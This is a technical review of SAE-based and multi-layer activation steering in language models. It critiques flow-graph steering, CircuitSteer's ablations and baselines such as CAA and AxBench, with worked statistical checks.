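| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

In two models, they also compared their schedule with three other ways of spreading the same total strength: an equal share for every layer, random shares, and a band of layers around the best single layer. Their schedule did best, so it matters which layers they steer. But they tuned the strength for single-layer steering separately, so those scores may reflect a different total.

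In *First-Order Steering* (2026), which turns changes in a model's weights into steering vectors, the effect of steering more layers also depends on the model. Steering all layers instead of one raised the rate at which the model followed the target behaviour from 64.7% to 81.2% in Qwen and from 32.0% to 34.3% in Gemma, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% in Mistral. In both studies, a Mistral model did better with one layer.

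Spreading steering across layers might also make it easier to control. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) steered a model by scaling keys, which are part of the attention mechanism. Raising the strength shifted the model's internal state almost at once to a plateau, while steering more layers made the shift grow smoothly. The paper measured how far the activations moved, which is a poor guide to whether the text stayed good.

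### From a theme to a set of features

Laptev and colleagues' general procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a few features for a theme, using their Neuronpedia descriptions.
2. Build a flow graph from each one, covering layers 0 to 25.
3. Read the descriptions along the graph and keep the features that stay on theme. If there are too few good ones, search for more.
4. Steer the features that remain.

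In the last step, per-layer steering changes the selected features at only one layer, $l$, while cumulative steering changes the selected features at layer $l$ and every earlier layer.

To suppress a theme, they rescale the features' activations with the coefficient $r$, as in the deactivation test. To promote one, they add the decoder directions to the stream on every token:

$$\mathbf{h}_t \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_t + \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\mathsf T}$$

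The columns of $\mathbf{V}$ are the decoder directions and $\mathbf{s}$ lists their strengths. Setting each strength by hand would be slow when a graph has dozens of features, so they derive all of them from one starting value $s$. They use three rules for a feature at layer $l$, in a graph that runs from $l_{start}$ to $l_{end}$:

- **Constant:** $s' = s$.
- **Linear:** $s' = kl + b$, with $k = (s^*-s)/(l_{end}-l_{start})$ and $b = s - k\,l_{start}$. The strength goes in a straight line from $s$ at the first layer to $s^*$ at the last.
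- **Exponential:** $s' = s\,e^{\alpha l}$, which falls with depth when $\alpha$ is negative.

They chose $\alpha=-0.05$ and $s^*=1$ by generating a small batch of texts and judging the balance between theme and coherence by eye. For a graph from layer 5 to layer 18 with one feature per layer and $s=10$, the rules give these strengths:

| Layer | Constant | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
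| 5 | 10 | 10 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 10 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 18 | 10 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Sum over all 14 layers | 140 | 77 | 80 |

The exponential rule starts at 7.8 because it counts layers from the beginning of the model, not the beginning of the graph. More importantly, steering one feature with $s=10$ adds 10 in total, while cumulative steering with the same $s$ adds between 77 and 140. Describing cumulative steering as "several small pushes" is therefore misleading unless $s$ is much lower.

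Laptev and colleagues justify the falling rules by arguing that the more features one steers, the less strength each later one should need. But activations also change in size with depth. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's own length, because a fixed strength could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. Measurements on Llama 3.2 3B in *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) suggest that the strength should rise with depth. The best value was 0.7 at layer 4, 1.0 at layer 7, 4.5 at layer 14 and 25 at layer 27. These values come from one randomly chosen pair of writing styles, and the method steers one layer at a time, so they don't rule out a falling schedule for cumulative steering.

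Laptev and colleagues partly correct for this with folding, which multiplies each decoder direction by its feature's threshold. If the threshold were 2 at layer 5 and 8 at layer 18, the exponential rule would add a vector of length 16 at layer 5 and 33 at layer 18. The added vector can therefore grow with depth even though the rule's coefficient shrinks.

### Suppressing talk of physics

The suppression experiment used the theme "Scientific concepts and entities", which covers subjects such as black holes and quantum mechanics. It started from ten residual-stream features, including the particle-physics feature 24/res/14548. The others respond to topics such as gravity, dark matter, quantum theories and electromagnetic interactions.

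They then had the model continue one prompt, "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is", for up to 96 tokens. They sampled at a temperature of 1.27, which makes unlikely words more likely than usual. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each text from 0 to 5 for coherence and for the presence of three subjects: people and their achievements, scientific concepts, and research methods. The overall score was

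$$(1-\text{topic})\times\text{coherence}$$

The formula makes sense only if the ratings are first divided by 5, a step the paper doesn't mention. A text rated 1 for topic and 4 for coherence then scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Very different texts can get the same score. A fluent text that still discusses physics a good deal (topic 3, coherence 5) scores 0.40, as does a clumsy one that barely mentions it (topic 1, coherence 2.5 on average).

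Steering with graph features scored higher than steering with the ten starting features, and this held across a range of strengths. Laptev and colleagues conclude that the additional features make the result less sensitive to the choice of strength. They also found that cumulative steering beat the per-layer method. With gentle suppression, many layers gave similar results, and with stronger suppression the best layer moved towards the start of the model. (They write that a "larger $r$" suppresses better, but under their own formula $r$ above 1 strengthens a feature, so they probably mean a larger reduction.)

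The baseline is called single-layer steering, but the ten starting features lie at seven different layers: 3, 18, 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24. The experiment therefore compares one multi-layer selection with another. It can't show whether steering several layers beats steering one feature, because none of the methods steered only one feature.

The lower sensitivity to strength may have a simple cause. Suppose a feature's strength is 10, its threshold is 1 at every layer, the SAE reads the stream again after each edit, and no block writes the feature again.

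| Share of the strength kept by each edit | Left after one edit | Left after edits at ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.6 |

With one edit, the choice between 80% and 50% makes a clear difference. With ten, nearly all of the feature is gone either way. In the second row, the feature falls below its threshold after four edits, and the remaining six do nothing. Real blocks may write the feature again between edits, in which case removing it at each layer would have a benefit that one edit can't provide. The published scores don't show whether this happens.

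The comparison may also favour the graph methods by chance. Laptev and colleagues plotted the best suppression scores, which for the graph methods were presumably picked from up to 26 choices of $l$. The starting set has no such choice. If 26 settings were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. The size of this effect depends on the number of texts per setting, which they don't give. Choosing $l$ on one batch of texts and scoring it on another would avoid the problem.

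They suspect that early removal works better because later layers can restore general language ability, much like self-repair. This fits the result that strong suppression works best early. If they are right, coherence should also recover after an early edit while the topic stays suppressed. Reporting the coherence and topic ratings separately for each layer would test this.

This prompt is a strange test of suppression because a sensible continuation almost has to mention physics. The judge's instructions define coherence as clear, grammatical language, so a text that ignored the question and discussed football could receive full marks. A good score therefore shows that the model stopped writing about scientific concepts, but not that it could still answer the question. The ratings for the other two subjects could show whether suppression also removed people and research methods, which would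 make it less specific than the theme's name suggests. Laptev and colleagues discuss only the rating for scientific concepts in this experiment.

### Promoting a theme

To test promotion, they took four layer-12 features, for anger and frustration, mental health, weddings, and religion. Chalnev and colleagues had already used these features for steering, which left less room to pick ones that suited the method. They built each graph forward and backward from layer 12, cut it with the similarity thresholds of 0.5 and 0.15, and had the model continue "I think" for up to 36 tokens.

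Here the baseline is much closer to steering one feature, because per-layer steering at layer 12 uses only the starting feature and any MLP or attention features that passed the threshold. Cumulative steering typically strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent. For instance, the religion graph could push the model towards biblical language, and Laptev and colleagues note that the graph's earlier layers also relate to such language.

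This result is hard to separate from the effect of stronger steering, because steering a single feature harder also tends to strengthen the topic and damage the text. Suppose per-layer steering produced a topic rating of 0.4 with a coherence of 0.9, and cumulative steering produced 0.7 and 0.5. The products, 0.36 and 0.35, are almost the same, so cumulative steering might only have traded more coherence for a stronger topic. To show an advantage, it would need a stronger topic at equal coherence, or better text at equal topic strength. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later method that also builds on links between features, warns that the effects of steering at several layers compound and can make fluency collapse.

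The judge's instructions may also have favoured the graphs. GPT-4o mini was to count anything with an explainable connection to the theme. For example, text about the architecture of ancient Rome should score highly for the history of Rome. A flow graph includes features that are related to the theme without matching it exactly, so text about official agreements could count towards weddings, though a stricter judge would have treated it as off-topic.

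Layer 12 wasn't always the best place to steer, even though all four starting features came from there. The best layer also varies for other steering methods. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) tested every fifth layer at three strengths and found that the best layer varied greatly between concepts, so comparing methods at one fixed layer can mislead. Flow graphs are useful because they supply candidate features at other layers. But a graph method that can choose its layer has an advantage over a baseline fixed at layer 12, so a fair comparison would let the baseline choose its layer too.

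### The best result came from layer 5

The fifth theme was "Research methodology and experimentation". Laptev and colleagues started from ten features at layers 12, 16, 18, 23, 24 and 25, built their graphs, and selected parts of them by hand, based on meaning and similarity thresholds. They used the prompt from the suppression experiment. Features at layer 5 gave the best score, although none of the starting features was from that layer.

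This is the most striking claim for the graphs, because it suggests that they can find useful features that a search by theme would miss. The steering strengths make it less convincing. For the per-layer method, they used the exponential rule with $s=8$ and $\alpha=-0.05$, so the strength depended on which layer they steered:

| Layer steered | Per-layer strength | Cumulative strength |
|---|---|---|
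| 0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 4.4 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 3.3 | 0.03 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 0.01 |

Before any adjustment by folding, a feature at layer 5 received 2.6 times the steering strength of one at layer 24. The Llama measurements suggest that the best strength also varies with depth, so the strength at layer 5 may have been close to ideal and the strength at layer 24 much too weak. The layer comparison therefore can't separate the effect of feature quality from the effect of steering strength.

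In the cumulative runs, $s$ was 3 and $\alpha$ was −0.25. With these values, strength falls so steeply that layers 0 to 5 receive 78% of the total, assuming one feature per layer. Because the additions past layer 12 are close to zero, a cumulative run that ends at layer 24 is nearly the same as one that ends at layer 12, and it hardly uses the layers where most of the starting features are. Comparing the per-layer and cumulative methods under these settings therefore gives little evidence about whether spreading strength over the whole model helps.

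Laptev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune these parameters properly and that the conclusion could change. The prompt is also a problem, because a question about what is wrong with theoretical physics already invites remarks about experiments and evidence. The model may therefore have scored fairly well on this theme without steering, which would make differences between layers harder to see.

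One could check the result by finding the best steering strength for each layer separately, then comparing the layers at those strengths on new prompts. One could also search the layer-5 dictionary directly for features on research methods. If any of them steered equally well, the graph would have saved some effort without revealing anything unusual.

### A missing control

All of these experiments ran on Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 model, with two prompts, one judge, short texts and hand-set strengths. All-layer *First-Order Steering* gained only 2.3 points in Gemma, compared with 16.5 in Qwen, so results from a single model are a poor guide to how much spreading the steering across layers helps in general.

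The most important missing experiment is a control that steers unrelated features at the same layers with the same total strength. For promotion, one could replace each graph feature with a random feature from the same dictionary, scaled so that the added vector has the same length. Random features should do little to raise the topic rating, but they would show how much coherence the model loses just from adding vectors of that length. If graph features reduced coherence less than random ones, that would support the idea that steering along a model's own features is gentler.

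For suppression, the control features must be active on the same tokens at a similar strength, because rescaling an inactive feature changes nothing. The control matters more here because almost any strong disturbance could move the text away from physics. If removing unrelated features also lowered the topic rating without hurting grammar, part of the reported gain would come from general disruption of the model, which can't be separated from targeted removal of the theme using the score alone.

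Matching the total length of the pushes would still leave some differences, because the same push can change the output more at one layer than another. One could also match how far each method moves the output probabilities, as Kaneko and colleagues did, and then compare topic and coherence.

Some of Laptev and colleagues' conclusions are supported even without the control. They used their graphs to find features outside the starting layers that influenced the text, and steering more of these features could strengthen a theme. For one physics prompt, steering the features from the graphs also suppressed the theme better than steering the ten features chosen by hand. The evidence that many small interventions preserve the text better is much weaker, because cumulative promotion often made the text worse and the suppression score combines topic and coherence in one number. The layer-5 result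 doesn't show that early features are better, because too many other things varied along with the layer.

The baseline may also have been weak. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that selecting features better makes single-feature steering on Gemma 2 9B considerably stronger, in several cases on par with fine-tuning a small set of added weights. A feature that someone picked from its Neuronpedia description is therefore fairly easy to beat, especially for a method that can also use more features, steer at more layers and steer more strongly.

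## Does the graph itself explain the gains of multi-layer steering?

In the first flow-graph steering tests, Laptev and colleagues changed more features than their baselines did, often with more total strength, so it was unclear how much the links themselves helped. Saadatinia and colleagues' CircuitSteer, introduced in August 2026, provides better evidence. The team also tested versions with no alignment rule, a reversed rule, random features, or only one layer. The full method worked on more tasks than any competitor. Removing the alignment rule made a difference on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), but on toxicity the change was too small to distinguish from noise.

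### From linked pairs to one vector per layer

CircuitSteer starts from two sets of prompts. The target prompts $D_+$ show the behaviour to suppress, such as toxic language, and the contrast prompts $D_-$ don't. Take feature $i$ at one layer and feature $j$ at the next layer that has an SAE. Their decoder directions are $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$, and their strengths on prompt $x$ are $z_i(x)$ and $z_j(x)$. The edge $i\to j$ is present on $x$ if

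$$z_i(x) > 1.5,\qquad z_j(x) > 1.5,\qquad \cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j) > 0.10$$

The rule therefore requires both shared activity, which Balcells and colleagues used for their graph, and similar directions, which Laptev and colleagues used for theirs. Each edge then gets a specificity score:

$$S(i\to j) = P(i\to j \mid D_+) - P(i\to j \mid D_-)$$

Here $P$ is the share of prompts in a set on which the edge is present. An edge that appears on 40% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.30. An edge that appears on 90% and 88% scores only 0.02 and probably reflects something common to both sets, such as ordinary grammar. The method drops edges that score 0.05 or less and keeps the top 30 of the rest.

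Let $F_l$ be the set of features at layer $l$ that belong to at least one kept edge. CircuitSteer averages their decoder directions and adds the result to the residual stream:

$$\mathbf{v}_l = \frac{1}{|F_l|}\sum_{i\in F_l}\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \mathbf{h}_l \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_l + \lambda\,\mathbf{v}_l$$

The same strength $\lambda$ applies to all layers, and a negative $\lambda$ suppresses the behaviour. Finding the edges for 500 examples in Gemma 2 2B took about 38 seconds on one GPU.

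After the averaging, it no longer matters which feature links to which. The graph only selects features, so any other method that selected the same ones would produce the same intervention. The kept edges don't have to form a lineage either. An edge between layers 6 and 12 and another between layers 18 and 24 would both contribute, even with no path between them.

The team says that averaging gives $\lambda$ a consistent effect however many features a layer has. This is true only if the features at a layer point in nearly the same direction, which the edge rule doesn't check because it never compares features at the same layer. If $m$ features are at right angles to each other, their average has length $1/\sqrt{m}$. In one Gemma run the method kept 33 features over four layers, or about eight per layer, which would give a length of about 0.35. Two versions of the method with the same $\lambda$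 can therefore push the model by different amounts.

### Links that jump several layers

The paper's formulas link layer $l$ to layer $l+1$, but the team placed SAEs only at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 3, 8, 16, 24 and 29 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An edge therefore spans six layers in Gemma and five or eight in Llama. Laptev and colleagues avoided such jumps because distant layers are hard to match directly.

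This helps to explain the low similarity threshold. If a direction drifts at random and each one-layer step has a similarity of 0.68, the expected similarity after six steps is about 0.10, so a weak link across six layers could come from a real lineage. But a similarity of 0.10 corresponds to an angle of 84°, so two features can meet the threshold while being nearly perpendicular.

In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions have a similarity above 0.10 only about once in a million pairs, but real features are not random directions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) lists pairs of similar features from a single layer of the same model. A feature for medical test results has a similarity of 0.442 to one for punctuation marks that indicate pauses, while a feature for strong frustration or anger has a similarity of only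 0.201 to one for profanity and negative emotions. Even allowing for errors in the feature descriptions, a similarity of 0.2 or 0.4 is weak evidence that two features share a meaning, and CircuitSteer accepts similarities as low as 0.10.

Saadatinia and colleagues justify the alignment rule by arguing that misaligned features interfere with each other in multi-layer steering. The residual stream carries each push forward, so opposite pushes would cancel. The rule mainly excludes pairs that oppose each other, and it adds little reinforcement at the threshold. Four equal pushes with a similarity of 0.10 between every pair add up to a vector only 14% longer than four pushes at right angles to each other.

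### Eight baselines on eight settings

The team tested both models on four tasks: toxicity in RealToxicityPrompts (web text), toxicity in Jigsaw (online comments), anger in a dataset of emotional texts, and sycophancy on multiple-choice questions. For each task, they built the vectors from 80% of the examples and tested on 100 others, split evenly between the target and contrast classes. The reduction $\Delta$ is the average drop in a score for the unwanted behaviour, such as a classifier's probability that the text is toxic.

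The eight baselines were:

- A prompt asking for the desired behaviour.
- Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples, at one layer.
- CAA at several layers.
- Representation engineering (RepE), which uses a direction that tracks the behaviour.
- Inference-time intervention (ITI), which shifts the outputs of 20 attention heads.
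- LoReFT, a small trained intervention.
- SpARE and SAE-SSV, two methods that steer SAE features at one middle layer.

| Model and task | CircuitSteer | Best baseline | Baselines with a usable setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.113 | 0.119 (ITI) | 7 of 8 |
| Gemma, Jigsaw | 0.072 | 0.027 (ITI) | 1 |
| Gemma, anger | 0.135 | 0.230 (ITI) | 6 |
| Gemma, sycophancy | 0.057 | none | 0 |
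| Llama, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.128 | 0.125 (SAE-SSV) | 4 |
| Llama, Jigsaw | 0.034 | 0.077 (ITI) | 7 |
| Llama, anger | 0.091 | 0.147 (RepE) | 4 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 0.156 | 0.356 (ITI) | 3 |

CircuitSteer was the only method with a usable setting in all eight rows, and SAE-SSV came next with six. But in five rows, at least one baseline had a larger reduction. ITI had a usable setting in five rows and beat CircuitSteer in four of them. On Llama's sycophancy test, even the prompt did better, at 0.202.

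Each test has only 50 target prompts, so some of these gaps mean little. For Gemma on RealToxicityPrompts, the one-sided 95% lower bound for CircuitSteer's reduction is 0.050, so its difference from ITI (0.113 against 0.119) could easily be due to chance. For Llama on Jigsaw, the lower bound is −0.024, so one of the eight successes can't be distinguished from no effect. The team also swept $\lambda$ from −4 to 2 and reported the best usable value. They mention using separate data to set the usability limits but not to choose $\lambda$, so the reported reductions may be somewhat too high.

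### What counts as usable

A setting counted as usable if it reduced the behaviour by at least 0.02 and had a normalised perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5. Normalised perplexity is the steered text's perplexity divided by the unsteered text's, so a value of 1 means the two are equally predictable. The team chose the limits by using a language model to judge fluency and then inspecting the text themselves, and applied them to every method.

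The upper limit removes text that has become erratic. The lower limit is much less strict. Even a ratio of 0.12, which means the steered text is about eight times as predictable as the original, passes easily. Such a low ratio can be a warning sign, because repetitive text is very predictable. It can also come from a few garbled texts in the unsteered sample that inflate the average, which is why the team uses median perplexity in some other tests. The ratio doesn't measure whether a continuation is true or relevant to the prompt.

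Coverage also depends on the other cut-off, the required reduction. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.04 would remove CircuitSteer's result for Llama on Jigsaw, but CircuitSteer would still lead, with seven usable rows against at most four for any baseline.

The comparison between CircuitSteer and CAA could depend on the range of strengths tested, though. CircuitSteer's vector is an average of directions of length 1, so it can't be longer than 1. CAA's vector is a difference between average activations, which can be much longer unless rescaled. CAA could then push the model far harder at the same $\lambda$ and leave the perplexity window at a lower $\lambda$. A finer sweep at low strengths might find usable settings that the sweep from −4 to 2 skipped. Comparing the methods at equal shifts in the output, as Kaneko and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

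The team has some further evidence that CircuitSteer does limited damage. With strong steering ($\lambda=-3$), accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.46 to 0.43 in Gemma and from 0.672 to 0.641 in Llama. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, it fell from 0.236 to 0.220 in Gemma and from 0.824 to 0.800 in Llama.

### Removing the alignment rule

The most direct test of the links compares the full method with four altered versions. The first drops the alignment rule but still requires both features to be active. The second keeps only edges between features with opposed directions. The third replaces the trained SAE with a random projection, and the fourth steers only one middle layer. The table shows the reduction for sycophancy and RealToxicityPrompts, with the normalised perplexity in brackets.

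| Version | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, toxicity | Gemma, sycophancy | Llama, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.075 (1.06) | 0.090 (0.12) | 0.054 (1.04) | 0.128 (1.49) |
| No alignment rule | 0.088 (0.97) | 0.073 (0.11) | unusable | 0.093 (1.34) |
| Opposed directions only | 0.046 (0.96) | 0.024 (1.04) | unusable | 0.043 (1.25) |
| Random features | 0.062 (1.01) | unusable | unusable | unusable |
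| One layer | 0.057 (0.94) | 0.090 (0.12) | unusable | 0.193 (1.04) |

Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that trained features, alignment and multiple layers are all necessary. The Gemma toxicity results don't support this. Dropping the alignment rule gave a slightly larger reduction in toxicity and a lower perplexity, and random features had 83% of the full method's effect. The reduction has a standard deviation of about 0.20 across prompts, so its standard error over 50 prompts is about 0.03. The reductions for the different versions range only from 0.046 to 0.088, so they can't be used to rank the versions reliably.

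Sycophancy scores vary much less between prompts, so those columns are more informative. In Llama, the reduction fell from 0.128 to 0.093 without the alignment rule and to 0.043 with opposed directions, which supports the claim that direction matters. But the full method's perplexity of 1.49 was barely inside the limit. The version without alignment reduced sycophancy less and harmed fluency less, but a shorter averaged vector could also explain both effects. Steering one layer worked best, with a reduction of 0.193 at a perplexity of 1.04. The team nevertheless describes the full method as the only one in Llama that meaningfully reduces sycophancy while preserving fluency.

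The sycophancy test on Gemma is the strongest evidence for the complete method, because all four altered versions fell outside the perplexity window. But each version ran at only one strength, $\lambda=-3$, so the table doesn't show whether weaker steering would have made the altered versions usable. Even the single-layer version failed at this strength, which may have been too high for it.

Reversing the alignment rule reduced the effect in every column, which shows that choosing features with opposed directions is a bad idea. But requiring alignment had mixed results compared with using no rule, so its value is unclear. Every version except the random one still draws its features from pairs that fire together. The paper doesn't include a version without links, which would score each feature by how much more often it fires on target prompts, then average the best ones at each layer.

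The reductions also differ a lot between experiments. For the full method on Gemma toxicity at $\lambda=-3$, the paper reports 0.075 in this table, 0.086 in a test that varies the number of layers, and 0.229 in one that varies the number of edges. Different prompts may explain some of this spread, but it is larger than any difference between versions in the toxicity columns.

### Different edges, similar steering

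Another set of experiments in the paper tests the links less directly, by keeping the same target prompts for Gemma and changing the contrast prompts. On toxicity, switching to general web text (OpenWebText) left only about 7% overlap between the old and new sets of edges, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either set. The new steering vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.60 to the old ones, and the toxicity reduction fell from 0.167 to 0.118, so the method kept about 70% of its effect with a mostly different set of edges.

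The sycophancy results were more fragile. The method had no effect when general text was the contrast, probably because the prompts differed in format as well as in sycophancy. A new sample of contrast prompts from the same domain cut the reduction from 0.070 to 0.014. When the team instead redrew both sets from fixed pools with two random seeds, the edge overlap was 0.58 and the reduction stayed at about 0.073.

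The similarity threshold had little effect on toxicity either. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.30 changed Gemma's reduction from 0.051 to 0.095 and Llama's from 0.097 to 0.096. Lowering it to 0.05 gave reductions of 0.071 for Gemma and 0.087 for Llama. The team interprets this as robustness, but it would also happen if alignment mattered little for toxicity. They didn't repeat the sweep on sycophancy, where the alignment rule seems to matter more.

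Saadatinia and colleagues are cautious about single edges, calling shared activity and alignment "candidate indicators" that approximate causal influence between layers without establishing it. They rely on the ablations for causal evidence, and those can show that the steering vector affects the output. To show that feature $i$ affects feature $j$, they would have to remove $i$ and measure $j$, as in the deactivation tests, and they didn't do this for their edges.

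### Better alignment or more layers?

The team applied CAA at the same layers as CircuitSteer to separate the effect of alignment from that of the number of layers. The table gives results for Gemma on RealToxicityPrompts at $\lambda=-3$, with normalised perplexity in brackets.

| Layers steered | CircuitSteer | CAA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 (0.75) | 0.101 (1.31) |
| 2 | 0.055 (0.84) | 0.101 (2.67) |
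| 3 | 0.071 (0.97) | 0.101 (3.83) |
| 4 | 0.086 (0.92) | 0.101 (6.37) |

CircuitSteer improved with each added layer, while CAA damaged the text more with each one. But CAA at one layer left the text usable and reduced toxicity more than CircuitSteer did at four. CAA's reduction stayed at 0.101 as layers were added, which suggests that one layer had already removed nearly all the toxicity the classifier could detect, so more layers could only do harm. Spreading weaker CAA steering over four layers would be a fairer comparison. In Llama, CAA's perplexity ratio stayed in the usable range at every number of layers, between 0.29 and 0.72.

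Across the full range of strengths, CAA at the same four layers of Gemma reached a usable toxicity reduction of 0.232, about twice CircuitSteer's 0.113. However, only two of CAA's seven settings were usable, compared with all seven of CircuitSteer's. On sycophancy, CAA's only usable setting was $\lambda=0$, which means no steering. CircuitSteer is therefore easier to tune within the tested range, but CAA is stronger on toxicity.

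Results on the larger Qwen3.5-27B suggest that most of the gain over single-layer steering in that model came from steering more layers rather than from the graph. At $\lambda=-3$ on RealToxicityPrompts, CAA reduced toxicity by 0.197 at one layer and by 0.383 at several layers, while CircuitSteer reduced it by 0.419. At $\lambda=-1$, multi-layer CAA had the larger reduction, 0.241 compared with 0.212 for CircuitSteer. The same caveat about vector length applies here.

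### Do SAE features beat simple baselines at all?

A graph of SAE features can't help much if the features are poor tools for steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that SAE features steer poorly. They took 500 concepts from the Neuronpedia descriptions of Gemma Scope features and steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B while the models answered ordinary requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on concept presence, instruction following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

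| Method | Average score | Win rate against the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering direction) | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of average activations | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | – |

The difference of average activations, essentially the method behind CAA, beat the SAE with only 144 training examples per concept. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the SAE's poor result to Neuronpedia's descriptions, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas. When they instead chose the feature that best detected each concept in the training examples, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 (where 0.5 is chance), but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. This fits Bal's toy model, in which the features that write a concept well may not be the ones that detect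 it.

Some researchers replied that features should be chosen by their effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gave each feature an output score, which measures whether the feature's effect on the model's next-token probabilities matches the tokens its direction is expected to promote. Discarding features with low output scores made steering more successful, even in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The control was to discard random sets of the same size. Saadatinia and colleagues cite this work as a motivation for their alignment rule, but the rule compares two directions inside the model and does not measure any effect on the output.

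In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels instead. They matched features to the tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On some forums, steering with a single feature of Gemma 2 9B scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but below prompting. Dropping the output score from their selection lowered the scores only slightly, which suggests that good labels mattered most.

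Part of the improvement may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. The LoRA figure comes from the original AxBench concepts, so it isn't directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the gap in concept rating between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed, which easier labels alone wouldn't explain. They still regard feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in products.

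AxBench steers with one feature at a time, whereas the methods that Liu, Wang and Zou tested combine many. This makes them more like CAA than they first appear. If $\bar z_i^+$ and $\bar z_i^-$ are a feature's average strengths on the two sets of examples, then

$$\sum_i (\bar z_i^+ - \bar z_i^-)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

is the difference between the average activations as the SAE rebuilds them. Using every feature would thus reproduce CAA's vector, apart from the reconstruction error. Selecting features removes parts of that vector, and this helps if the removed parts are mostly noise. CircuitSteer also ignores how strong each feature is, because it gives every selected direction the same weight.

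Liu and colleagues' method uses decoder similarity within one layer. It takes the features with the highest statistical scores, then replaces some of the remaining choices with close neighbours of those features, weighted by similarity. They tested it on reducing toxicity in Gemma 2 2B with four scoring rules. Using similar neighbours raised the success rate by 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points over the usual selection. It also beat using random features from the same pool of high-ranked candidates by 2.0 to 6.1 points, so similarity helped pick useful features in this test. Across the three tasks tested on Gemma, the best version beat CAA on sentiment (50.5% against 42.5%) and toxicity (75.5% against 70.8%), but scored about the same on questions where the prompt contradicts what the model has learned (60.1% against 60.3%).

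The choice of baseline also affects the conclusions of other studies. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) reports that SAE steering of multilingual models worked better than steering individual dimensions of the residual stream. A single dimension usually mixes several concepts, so it is a weaker baseline than a difference of average activations.
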